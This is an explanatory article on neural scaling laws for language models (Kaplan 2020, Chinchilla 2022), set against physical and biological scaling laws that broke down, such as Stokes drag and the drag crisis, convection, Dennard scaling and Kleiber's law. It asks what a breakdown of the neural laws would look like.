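# Whether neural scaling laws can break down as physical scaling laws do, and what a breakdown would look like

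## What a scaling law says, in physics and in language models

A neural scaling law is a curve, fitted to measurements, that relates a language model's prediction error to the amount of computation and text used to train it and its number of parameters. In the simplest case, the error falls as a fixed power of one of these quantities, so each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Before training a model, developers use these curves to choose its size and forecast how well it will predict text.

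Physics, engineering and biology have scaling laws of the same form as the neural ones, and many of them fail outside the range in which they were measured. Whether the neural laws can fail in the same way matters partly because they might be used to justify large spending. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected the cost of the most expensive models to rise from about $100 million to several billion dollars by 2025, with a huge gain in capability if the scaling laws continued to hold.

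### Power laws and scale invariance

A power law is a relation of the form

y = A·x^(−α)

where A is a constant and α is the exponent. The minus sign suits quantities that fall as x grows, as prediction error does. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α·log x, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On a plot where both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by equal factors, a power law therefore appears as a straight line, and the exponent can be read off with a ruler. A departure from the law appears as a bend.

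A familiar example is the period of a pendulum, which for small swings is T = 2π·√(ℓ/g), where ℓ is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The period therefore grows as the length to the power ½. A pendulum 25 centimetres long takes about one second to swing out and back, a one-metre pendulum takes two, and a four-metre pendulum takes four. Quadrupling the length doubles the period, whatever the starting length. Physicists call this property scale invariance. Multiplying x by k always multiplies y by k^(−α), and no particular value of x is special. Exponential decay lacks this property because its law has a built-in time scale, such as the half-life of a radioactive substance.

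The distinction had practical consequences in AI. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) recalls that when AI researchers said learning converges exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure, since it could just as well be a power law.

The pendulum's law can also be derived from Newtonian mechanics. The derivation gives the exponent ½ and shows that the formula requires a small swing and constant gravity along the path. Anyone who knows the derivation can therefore predict where the formula will fail.

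### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to make these predictions from a large body of text. The standard measure of error is the loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss over those tokens would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 = 1.39.

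A lower loss is better. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, while uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and it is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Researchers usually measure it on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, so that a model can't lower its loss by memorising.

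Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. The parameters, N, are the adjustable numbers in the model. The tokens, D, are the pieces of text on which it trains. The compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple approximation ties them together:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the factor of six. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its predictions, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation. The approximation leaves out several smaller computations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters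 and found that the two agreed to within about 10 per cent.

### The law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained a large number of Transformers (the network design on which modern language models rest), from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, leaving out of the count the parameters that merely encode vocabulary and word position. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The team then asked how the loss changed with each resource when the other resources were not the bottleneck. For compute, divided as well as possible between model size and amount of training, the answer was

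L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

with C₀ about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, one such day being 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. Loss also followed power laws in parameters (exponent 0.076) and in tokens (0.095). The architecture's proportions hardly mattered: Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

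With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The paper notes that power laws of this kind bring diminishing returns.

Taken literally, the formula implies that loss approaches zero as compute grows, which cannot happen because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and also pointed out a contradiction between two of their own curves. Their analysis favoured using most of any extra compute for bigger models and little of it for more text. With enough compute, the loss predicted by the compute curve would therefore fall below the lowest loss that the data curve allowed for so little text. They estimated that the curves would cross at roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10²³ operations), a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens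 and a loss of 1.7, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and concluded that their laws must break down there or earlier. That was orders of magnitude beyond any model they had trained, but only a year or two later DeepMind trained Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, with 5.76 × 10²³ operations. By 2022 a different law had replaced the one that led to the contradiction.

### The Chinchilla law

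The replacement came from a question about budgets. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, since C ≈ 6ND, and somewhere between a tiny model that has read a great deal and a huge one that has read almost nothing lies the split that gives the lowest loss. A training run that uses this split is compute-optimal. The 2020 paper's advice was to let parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split by three methods, all of which put both exponents near one half. With ten times the compute, in other words, a developer should use about three times the parameters and three times the text. (The disagreement came largely from how the two teams had run and measured their training, a matter for a later section.)

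One of the three methods was to fit a formula for the loss of any model from its size and its training text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, that even a perfect predictor would have on this text. The middle term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on only D tokens.

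To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model on Gopher's compute budget with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its text. They named it Chinchilla, and the formula now carries the same name. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.08. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.16. With the floor of 1.69, the predicted loss is 1.94. The same arithmetic for Gopher gives a higher figure:

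| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher gained very little from its size and was held back considerably by a shortage of training text. As the formula implied, Chinchilla performed better in tests. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of text, and scored 67.6 per cent against 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the MMLU result, because Chinchilla had four times as much training text, which may have accidentally included more of the Pile's test text. Both comparisons are also imperfect because Chinchilla had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the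 parameters.

If parameters and tokens both grow in the compute-optimal way, the formula gives loss as a function of compute, C. Both penalty terms then shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.15 with the fitted values. Ten times the compute thus removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. This 0.15 is not directly comparable with the 0.050 of 2020, because the earlier exponent describes the whole loss with no floor subtracted. On a log-log plot, the reducible loss of the Chinchilla law is a straight line, while the total loss is a curve that slowly levels off.

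Neither law describes how a leading developer trains a model in 2026. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and cast doubt on the fitted constants. The form of the law has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still teaches the Chinchilla function and its rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. It adds that the rule is optimal only for minimizing loss at a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately go far above 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run.

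### Where the comparison with physics comes from

The comparison with physics comes partly from the researchers' backgrounds. Jared Kaplan spent most of a career in theoretical physics, on subjects from particle colliders to string theory, before turning to AI. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Kaplan, started out as a physics undergraduate. Both went on to co-found Anthropic, and Midha, in conversation with Amodei, said that four of its first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds. The 2020 paper compares its equations with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to the details of its molecules. The team also hoped to find a "statistical mechanics" underneath the "thermodynamics" they had observed. In *Scaling Laws in Machine Learning and GPT-3*, a talk to a physics department, Kaplan called the laws precise and very universal,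 and in 2025 described the trends "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy".

Sam Altman of OpenAI put the relationship more loosely in *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. As a statement about loss, this is close to the 2020 law when resources grow only tenfold, because a power law with an exponent as small as 0.05 is then hard to tell apart from a logarithm. The two diverge over many factors of ten, and neither the 2020 nor the 2022 formula includes "intelligence".

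Others have warned against the word "law". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has more than once likened scaling laws to Moore's law, the long-lived observation that computer chips double in power about every 18 months. In *Berlin Germany AI Tour Keynote*, Nadella (2024) called both of them empirical observations. Analytics India Magazine reports that Nadella put it more bluntly to people debating whether AI had hit a wall, reminding them that these "are not physical laws". In a November 2024 podcast remark, which the blogger Willison (2024) copied from a Bloomberg story, Amodei also called the name a misnomer, since scaling laws are only empirical regularities. Amodei would bet on them continuing but was not certain that they would. In a December 2025 article, Garland instead likened the neural laws to engineering rules that failed.

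The two camps disagree less than it seems, because Kaplan's claim is about how well the points fit a line, for which the evidence is good, while Nadella, Amodei and Garland are concerned with what happens beyond the last point, where a good fit is weaker support than it looks. For the pendulum's formula, we can tell from the derivation where it stops applying. Kaplan and colleagues admitted in an appendix that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that without one it was difficult to know when to trust them. They also noted that the scale constants, such as C₀, depend on how text is split into tokens and so have no fundamental meaning. The constant g in the pendulum's formula, by contrast, does have a physical meaning. Amodei later told the podcaster Patel that the success of scaling was still almost entirely an empirical fact. Theorists have since proposed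 several explanations, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still distinguishes empirical laws from theorems, and cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

### Four meanings of "breakdown"

People who announce that scaling has broken down, or deny it, are often talking about different things.

If the law itself breaks, the loss of well-trained models departs from the fitted curve at some new scale, and other teams find the same departure when they repeat the work. The loss floor already included in the curve doesn't explain the departure. Similarly, a pendulum's period departs from the small-swing formula when the swing becomes wide.

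A scaling law may also hold perfectly and still predict disappointing returns. With the 2020 exponent, halving the loss takes a million times the compute, and a developer will run out of money, chips or electricity long before any result deviates from the law.

An apparent break in a scaling law is sometimes caused by a fault in the training. When asked what would persuade him that the curve was changing, Kaplan replied that he would first suspect a badly chosen architecture, an unseen bottleneck, or a problem with numerical precision. Over five years, he had repeatedly found that apparent failures of scaling were mistakes of this sort. His habit is reasonable for someone who runs large training jobs, but it also makes a true break harder to recognise, because there is always another possible training fault to rule out.

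The law may also hold for loss but give us little information about ability. Neither formula has a term for writing a working program or proving a theorem. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem with a comparison from economics. We can't tell from an economy's smooth growth which technologies are producing it, and a smooth fall in loss may likewise hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

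## How scaling laws have failed in physics, engineering and biology

Scaling laws outside AI have broken down in several ways, and in most cases researchers later worked out why. Some laws gradually gave way to another law, some stopped holding at a particular size, and physicists still disagree about whether one deviates from its predictions at all. How much warning researchers had depended on what they had measured and whether they had derived the law or only fitted it to data.

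### What a derivation guarantees

Dimensional analysis can derive a scaling law from the units of the quantities involved alone. An equation can't set seconds equal to metres, which rules out most possible formulas. In 1914 Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, published a general result now called the Buckingham π theorem. If an equation relates n quantities whose units involve k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, one can rewrite it as a relation among n − k dimensionless numbers, which are combinations of the quantities in which all the units cancel.

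A pendulum's swing involves four quantities (period T, length ℓ, mass m and gravitational acceleration g) and three dimensions (mass, length and time). That leaves one dimensionless number, gT²/ℓ. It has nothing else to depend on, so it must be a constant, and the period must grow as the square root of the length. Mass drops out because no other quantity includes units of mass to cancel it. The constant's value, 4π², has to be derived from mechanics or measured.

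This reasoning can fail if the list of quantities omits one that matters. A complete list for the pendulum includes the angle of swing, which is also a pure number, so gT²/ℓ is some function of the angle that units alone can't determine. The function is nearly constant for small swings, but a pendulum released from the horizontal takes 18 per cent longer to swing out and back than the simple formula gives.

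The theorem also becomes less informative as the list of quantities grows. NIST's *The Life of (Buckingham) Pi* recounts Buckingham's own example, the thrust of a ship's propeller. Thrust depends on the propeller's diameter and rotation rate, the ship's speed, gravity, and the density and viscosity of seawater. These seven quantities involve three dimensions, which leaves four dimensionless numbers. The one containing thrust is an unknown function of the other three, so the theorem doesn't give an exponent.

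Two systems of different sizes should behave alike if their dimensionless numbers are equal. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) compares two devices for measuring the friction of fluid in a pipe. One, at Princeton, weighs about 25 tons, and the other, at the University of Oregon, weighs about an ounce. Where their ranges overlap, their results agree to within about 2 per cent. Engineers rely on this similarity to avoid extrapolating. A six-metre model submarine towed through water reaches only about 1/36 of the full-size vessel's Reynolds number (the dimensionless number that matters most for such flows), so it is a poor guide to the turbulence around the real vessel. NASA therefore built a wind tunnel that uses cold, compressed air to come close to the full-size submarine's Reynolds number.

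Some exponents follow from units alone. When a strong explosion releases energy E at a point in air of density ρ, the combination Et²/ρ has units of metres to the fifth power, so the radius of the shock wave must grow with time t as t^(2/5). In the similar-looking case of an implosion, where a spherical shock wave shrinks towards its centre, the exponent doesn't follow from dimensional analysis and varies with the parameters of the problem, as *The role of self-similarity in singularities of PDE's* (2008) points out. The radius is proportional to the time left before the wave reaches the centre, raised to the power of about 0.72 in air and 0.69 in helium.

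The Russian mathematician Grigory Barenblatt gave the general account of this difference. Physicists often simplify a problem by dropping a dimensionless number because it is extremely small. This is safe under complete similarity, where the result approaches a finite, non-zero limit as the number shrinks. Under incomplete similarity there is no such limit, and the result depends on the number, however small it gets, through a power whose exponent can't be found from the units alone. *Self-similar solutions of the second kind in nonlinear filtration* (Barenblatt and Sivashinskii, 1969) adopted a definition along these lines from earlier work on gases, in which the exponent comes from solving differential equations.

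One of Barenblatt's examples is a mound of groundwater that spreads through porous rock. If no water is lost, dimensional analysis correctly gives the height at the centre, which falls as t^(−1/3) once the mound is much wider than it was at the start. *Why dimensional analysis works* (Maruoka, 2026) gives the solution for rock that absorbs some of the water as it passes. The height then falls as t^(−1/(3−2c)), where c depends on the porosity of the rock and its fissures, so the exponent is −1/2 when c is one half. The initial width of the mound continues to affect the height, however far the water spreads. *Complete and incomplete similarity. Self-similar solutions of the first and second kind* (Barenblatt, 2003) calls the simplicity of the first calculation "illusory", because a seemingly slight change to the problem leaves its idealised version with no solution.

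It can be hard to tell which kind of similarity applies. In turbulent flow along a wall, the classical law is that the fluid's speed varies with the logarithm of the distance from the wall. This law rests on the assumption that the rate at which speed changes with distance doesn't depend on viscosity or the width of the pipe. *Does Fully-Developed Turbulence Exist?* questions that assumption and considers a power law instead, with an exponent that changes with the Reynolds number.

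*AI Buckingham* (2026) notes that in cases of incomplete similarity, the exponents have to come from further physical analysis or from data. Measuring an exponent is therefore not a sign of poor science. But an exponent taken from data alone comes without a stated assumption, like the pendulum's small swing, to show where the law will fail.

### Drag on a sphere

A crossover is a change from one scaling regime to another, each with its own exponent. A standard example is the drag on a sphere moving through a fluid. The drag force depends on the sphere's diameter d and speed V, and on the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ. These five quantities combine into two independent dimensionless numbers. The first is the Reynolds number, Re = ρVd/μ, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. The second is the drag coefficient, which is the drag force divided by ½ρV² and by the sphere's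 cross-sectional area. The Buckingham π theorem shows that the drag coefficient is a function of Re, but doesn't determine that function.

In 1851 George Stokes derived the drag coefficient for flows so slow, small or viscous that inertia is negligible. It equals 24/Re, a straight line of slope −1 on log-log axes. The table compares this law with Clift, Grace and Weber's experimentally fitted formulas, as reproduced in Subramanian's *Drag on spherical particles and steady settling velocities*.

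| Reynolds number | Stokes's law, 24/Re | Drag coefficient fitted to experiments | Fitted value ÷ Stokes's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 | 244 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 24 | 27 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.47 | 20 |

Stokes's law predicts drag accurately at low Reynolds numbers. Extrapolated to a Reynolds number of 1,000, roughly that of a falling raindrop two millimetres across, it gives one twentieth of the true drag.

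The breakdown of Stokes's drag law was predictable from both measurements and theory. The measured drag coefficient is already 13 per cent above the law's prediction at a Reynolds number (Re) of 1, and the gap widens steadily as Re increases. Stokes neglected inertia in his derivation, and Re measures how much inertia matters, so the error should grow with Re. Theory also supplies the first correction, which is the second term in Subramanian's formula for the lowest range of Re, 24/Re + 9/2.

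Above a Reynolds number of about 1,000, pressure differences between the front and back of the sphere dominate, and the drag coefficient stays near 0.4 to 0.5. The drag force, which grew in proportion to speed at low Reynolds numbers, now grows as the square of speed. Maruoka (2022), in *A framework for crossover of scaling law as a self-similar solution*, describes such changes in general terms. A power law appears where one dimensionless number is too small to affect the result, and the crossover begins when that number becomes large enough to matter. Maruoka tested the idea by dropping steel balls onto a soft silicone board and filming them at 10,000 frames a second. In fast impacts the board behaved like a spring and its deformation followed one power law, but in slow impacts its viscosity had time to act and the deformation departed from that law. Plotted in the right variables, a single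 curve described both regimes and the transition between them.

The next change in a sphere's drag is much more abrupt. Near Re = 3 × 10⁵, the drag coefficient falls by a factor of about five, according to Princeton University. This drop is called the drag crisis. It happens when the boundary layer, the thin layer of fluid that the surface slows down, becomes turbulent. The turbulent layer stays attached further round the back of the sphere, which leaves a narrower wake and a smaller pressure difference.

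Its discovery began with a disagreement over measurements, according to Reflets de la physique (2020), the journal of the French Physical Society. Gustave Eiffel had measured the drag on spheres in a wind tunnel in Paris. In 1912 Otto Föppl, a researcher at Göttingen, suspected that Eiffel's values were plainly wrong, because measurements at Göttingen were twice as large. Eiffel replied that the two laboratories agreed below a certain speed. Above it the drag fell by almost half, and the Göttingen tunnel could not reach that speed. Ludwig Prandtl, who ran the Göttingen laboratory, used plans from Eiffel to raise the tunnel's speed from 10 to 23 metres a second. He then confirmed and explained the effect.

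Föppl's suspicion was reasonable, because the Göttingen curve was flat and the average drag gives no sign of the coming drop. Deshpande, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental investigation of boundary layer transition in flow past a bluff body*, recorded the force on a smooth sphere from moment to moment. The average drag stayed almost constant until the crisis, at about Re = 3.3 × 10⁵, but the sideways forces and the fluctuations grew beforehand, a warning that the averages alone would have missed. During the crisis, the drag coefficient jumped at random between about 0.29 and 0.09, and the lower value became more frequent as the speed rose.

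Rough surfaces and turbulence in the oncoming air can substantially shift the Reynolds number at which the drag coefficient drops, as *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries in Turbulent Flow* (2026) notes. Eiffel's sphere, 16.2 centimetres across, reached its critical speed at about 12 metres a second. Its Reynolds number at that speed was only about 1.3 × 10⁵, probably because the air in his tunnel was turbulent. The depth of the drop also varies. *Polymer and surface roughness effects on the drag crisis for falling spheres* (2007) found that just after the drop, spheres falling through water had twice the drag coefficient of spheres held in a wind tunnel. *Data Correlation for Drag Coefficient for Sphere* (Morrison, 2013) fits one equation to the whole curve, including the drop, but advises against using it above Re = 10⁶.

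### Critical points in small samples

Some power laws simply stop at a largest or smallest scale, called a cutoff. The best-understood examples occur near critical points, such as the temperature T_c above which a magnet loses its magnetism. Let t = (T − T_c)/T_c be the fractional distance from that temperature. As t shrinks, the susceptibility χ, which measures how strongly the material responds to a weak magnetic field, grows as a power law:

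χ ∝ t^(−γ)

The power law arises because neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. The typical size of the aligned regions, called the correlation length, also grows as a power law, t^(−ν). In an infinite sample, it would become infinite at T_c, and the material would look the same at every magnification. In a real sample of width L, no region can be larger than L. Once the correlation length reaches that limit, the susceptibility stops growing and its straight line on log-log axes flattens into a plateau.

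In the early 1970s Michael Fisher and colleagues turned this into a quantitative method, finite-size scaling. Samples of all sizes should follow a single formula,

χ = L^(γ/ν) · f(t·L^(1/ν))

where f is the same function for every L. The standard test is the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of idealised atoms that each point up or down, for which γ is 7/4 and ν is 1. On a grid 100 atoms wide, the power law fails when t falls to about one hundredth. On a grid 1,000 atoms wide it lasts until about one thousandth, and the susceptibility peaks at a value 56 times as high (10^1.75). If a researcher plots χ divided by L^1.75 against t multiplied by L, the curves for all grid sizes fall on top of one another.

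The power law fails at the other end too, in a less obvious way. Far from the critical point it needs correction terms:

χ = A·t^(−γ)·(1 + B·t^θ + …)

In three-dimensional Ising magnets, γ is about 1.24 and θ about 0.5. If B were 1, for illustration, measurements around t = 0.1 would give a slope of 1.12, and only measurements much closer to T_c would give the true exponent. Over a modest range the points would still lie close to a straight line, so the fit would look good even though the exponent was wrong.

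A critical power law therefore holds only over a range of t, with corrections on one side and a cutoff on the other. Physicists can detect both limits because the local slope drifts as t changes and smaller samples round off earlier than larger ones. They can therefore forecast a large sample's cutoff from measurements of several small ones. Neural scaling laws may allow a similar test, since a model with too little training text levels off sooner than one with plenty.

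### Heat transport in turbulent convection

A layer of fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above begins to circulate once the temperature difference is large enough. The Rayleigh number, Ra, is a dimensionless measure of how strongly buoyancy drives the flow, and it grows with the temperature difference and with the cube of the layer's depth. The Nusselt number, Nu, is the total heat flow divided by the heat flow from conduction alone. Physicists agree that Nu grows roughly as a power of Ra in turbulent flow, but they have argued for some sixty years about whether the exponent rises at very high Ra.

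Each side has a derivation. If thin layers of fluid at the two plates limit the heat flow, the flow shouldn't depend on how far apart the plates are. Nu is then proportional to the depth and Ra to the depth cubed, so Nu grows as Ra^(1/3), the classical law that Malkus proposed in 1954. In 1962 Robert Kraichnan predicted that these layers would become turbulent at a high enough Ra, and that Nu would then grow as Ra^(1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. Physicists now call this the ultimate regime.

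Experiments in cold helium gas first produced conflicting results. According to Bolster and colleagues, one of whom led the Oregon group, that group's data followed a single power law with an exponent of 0.31 over 11 orders of magnitude in Ra. At about the same time, a Grenoble team with a nearly identical apparatus saw the exponent change from 0.31 to 0.39 near Ra = 2 × 10¹¹. Data from Göttingen then agreed with Oregon's, but a year after Bolster and colleagues reported this, the Göttingen group published its own evidence of a transition. *Flux scaling in Rayleigh Bénard convection* (2024) contrasts the 2012 experiments, which found an exponent of 0.38 from about Ra = 10¹⁴, with a 2020 study of a cell one tenth as wide as it was tall, which found an approach to the classical 1/3 up to Ra = 10¹⁵.

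Exponents of 0.31 and 0.39 are hard to tell apart in a laboratory. Two curves that start from the same value at Ra = 2 × 10¹¹ and follow these exponents differ by only 37 per cent at Ra = 10¹³. Extrapolated to the Earth's liquid outer core, where Ra is 7 × 10²⁴ by one estimate, they differ by a factor of about 12.

Computer simulations haven't ended the argument, even in two dimensions, where they require the least computation. According to *Scaling in two-dimensional Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (2025), Zhu and colleagues announced in 2018 that they had found the transition, but Doering and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with the classical law. Zhu and colleagues then ran two more simulations at higher Ra and declared that they had "irrefutably settled the issue", but the dispute continued.

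In *Ultimate regime of Rayleigh-Benard turbulence* (2024), Shishkina and Lohse argue that the experimental data sets they compare all steepen to about Ra^0.4 at their highest Rayleigh numbers. The steepening starts at a different point in each experiment, which they regard as consistent with a transition that depends on disturbances as well as on Ra, much as the drag crisis comes earlier in turbulent air. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because an experiment that shows no transition may just have had too few disturbances in its flow. *Scaling of high-Rayleigh-number convection based on internal convective boundary layer* (2024) offers a third reading, in which there is no transition and the local exponent gradually rises towards 1/2. *Two-dimensional Rayleigh-Bénard convection without boundaries* (2023) lists experiments and simulations that have reported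 different power laws over a wide range of Ra, and says the onset of the ultimate regime is unknown. In 2025, *Physical Mechanism Behind the Early Onset of the Ultimate State* still described the regime's existence as intensively debated.

The dispute persists for two practical reasons. First, the disputed points lie near the limits of each apparatus, where other conditions also change. A large temperature difference makes the fluid's density vary more than the theory assumes, and helium's Prandtl number, another dimensionless number that may affect the heat flow, changes near the most useful conditions. Second, the steep part of the curve covers only a short range. *Transient and steady convection in two dimensions* (2025) found that the local exponent varied considerably along data that seemed to follow a power law, and warned that fits over short ranges could mislead. A bend that appeared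 only in the few largest AI training runs would present both difficulties.

The competing accounts differ on whether the earlier data contained a warning. If the exponent changed gradually, the change would have been visible over many orders of magnitude. Kraichnan instead predicted a transition from theory, long before anyone could test it, and the data below the supposed onset do not determine where it should begin.

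### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in the US state of Washington, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 19 metres a second (68 kilometres an hour). It failed because the design calculations omitted a variable. Unlike the other cases here, this was the failure of a design rule. No one had fitted a power law to bridges, so the collapse was not a departure from a fitted trend.

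The rule was that a long suspension span needs less added stiffening in proportion to its length than a short one, because the weight of its deck pulls the cables taut, which helps the deck resist bending. Through the 1930s designers used this theory to build increasingly slender bridges. Leon Moisseiff, one of its leading advocates, gave the 853-metre Tacoma span a deck only 12 metres wide, with edge girders 2.4 metres deep, or about 1/350 of the span. His calculations were sound for traffic and steady wind pressure, and the bridge could have withstood a far stronger steady wind than the one that destroyed it.

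The calculations left out the effect of the deck's motion on the force of the wind, which changes as the deck twists and meets the air at a different angle. Below a critical wind speed, friction within the structure and air resistance drain energy from the twisting, and it dies away. Above that speed, the wind adds more energy in each cycle than these remove, and a small twist grows until something breaks. Engineers call this aeroelastic flutter. It differs from the resonance described in many textbooks, in which the wind happens to push at the bridge's natural frequency. Billah and Scanlan pointed out in 1991 that the wind would have shed eddies from the deck about once a second, whereas the deck twisted about once every five seconds.

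The bridge's designers had omitted a dimensionless number, the wind speed divided by the product of the deck's width and twisting frequency. It was about 8 when the bridge collapsed. A calculation for a steady load doesn't include frequency, so it can't include this number, and treating the other variables more carefully would not have revealed the danger.

There were warnings that the rule's variables did not capture. The deck had heaved up and down in moderate winds since its construction, which earned it the nickname Galloping Gertie. Other slender bridges of the period also moved, and wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. Engineers at the University of Washington were already testing models and had proposed remedies. But the heaving had seemed more a nuisance than a threat, and the twisting that destroyed the deck began on the full-size bridge only about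 an hour before it fell.

### Dennard scaling and Moore's law

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by the same factor, k. The electric fields inside stay the same, so the smaller device works as the larger one did. It switches k times as fast, uses 1/k² of the power and takes up 1/k² of the area, so the power used by each square millimetre of chip doesn't change. With k = 1.4, a chip could hold twice as many transistors, run them 40 per cent faster and get no hotter. Manufacturers followed these rules, at times loosely, for about three decades, and computers got faster with each generation.

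The recipe depended on lowering the voltage, but heat limited how far it could be lowered. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts by which a designer lowers its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. This 60-millivolt figure comes from the thermal energy of an electron and doesn't shrink with the transistor. The insulating layer inside the transistor had also become so thin, only a few atoms, that electrons were tunnelling through it.

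By about 2005, manufacturers could no longer reduce transistor voltage much below one volt without unacceptable current leakage. With the voltage fixed, smaller and faster transistors produced more heat per square millimetre, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds (the rate at which a chip performs its basic steps). According to the magazine Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

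The derivation of Dennard scaling was more useful than the record of clock speeds, which showed only a steady climb and then a plateau. In the original paper, Dennard and colleagues noted that the way a transistor turns off does not scale with its size. For decades voltages were high enough that this did not matter, but it later ended Dennard scaling.

Moore's law outlived Dennard's because it concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed. Manufacturers kept adding transistors by changing their materials and shapes, and used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. But Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors per chip at which each one cost the least. Asterisk reports that progress by this measure stalled in 2011, when the cost per transistor stopped falling. So when Nadella compares neural scaling laws to Moore's law, he is comparing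 them to a law that was still holding, had slowed or had already ended, depending on the quantity measured.

### Kleiber's law

Large animals use more energy than small ones, but less per kilogram. In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber plotted the resting metabolic rate of about a dozen kinds of mammals and birds, from a dove to a steer, and found that it grew as body mass to the power of about 3/4. This relationship became one of the best-known regularities in biology. The exponent was puzzling because animals lose heat through their skin, so one might expect metabolic rate to grow in proportion to surface area, which scales as mass to the power of 2/3.

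For decades biologists argued over whether metabolic rate in mammals scales with body mass to the power 2/3 or 3/4. Data sets dominated by small mammals tended to give exponents near 2/3, while those with more large mammals gave exponents near 3/4. In 1997 West, Brown and Enquist strengthened the case for 3/4 by deriving it from the branching network of blood vessels, which made the fitted exponent seem to follow from physics.

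In 2010 Kolokotrones and colleagues analysed metabolic rates from more than 600 species of mammal, covering about six orders of magnitude in body mass. On log-log axes, a curve fitted the data better than a straight line. Its slope increased with mass, from around 0.6 near the mass of a mouse to more than 0.8 near that of a horse, and differences in body temperature didn't account for the change. Researchers who disagreed about the exponent had been measuring different parts of this curve. The original blood-vessel model, which had been used to support a straight line, failed to reproduce the curvature.

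This took so long to notice because the curvature is slight over a narrow range of body mass. It adds about 0.03·(log M)² to the logarithm of the metabolic rate, where M is body mass. Over a hundredfold range of mass, the middle of the curve is only about 7 per cent away from a straight line drawn between its ends, but over a millionfold range the gap is nearly a factor of two. Species of the same mass differ by far more than 7 per cent, so no data set covering a narrow range of mass could have revealed the curvature.

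An exact power law should give the same exponent wherever one measures it, apart from noise. Here the exponent differed between data sets, rising with the size of the animals in the sample, which was a warning that the law was not exact. The same check works on neural loss curves, although a known floor in the law will also make their slope change.

### The failures compared

The drag crisis has its own row below because its shape and warning signs differ so much from those of the earlier, gradual crossover.

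| Type of failure | Cause | Shape on log-log axes | Advance warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual crossover: Stokes's law of drag | An effect that was negligible, inertia, becomes important | A straight line bends smoothly towards another slope | Yes: a growing gap from the line, and a stated assumption in the derivation |
| Sudden transition: the drag crisis | The boundary layer becomes turbulent | A flat line, then a steep drop | None in the average drag; growing fluctuations shortly beforehand |
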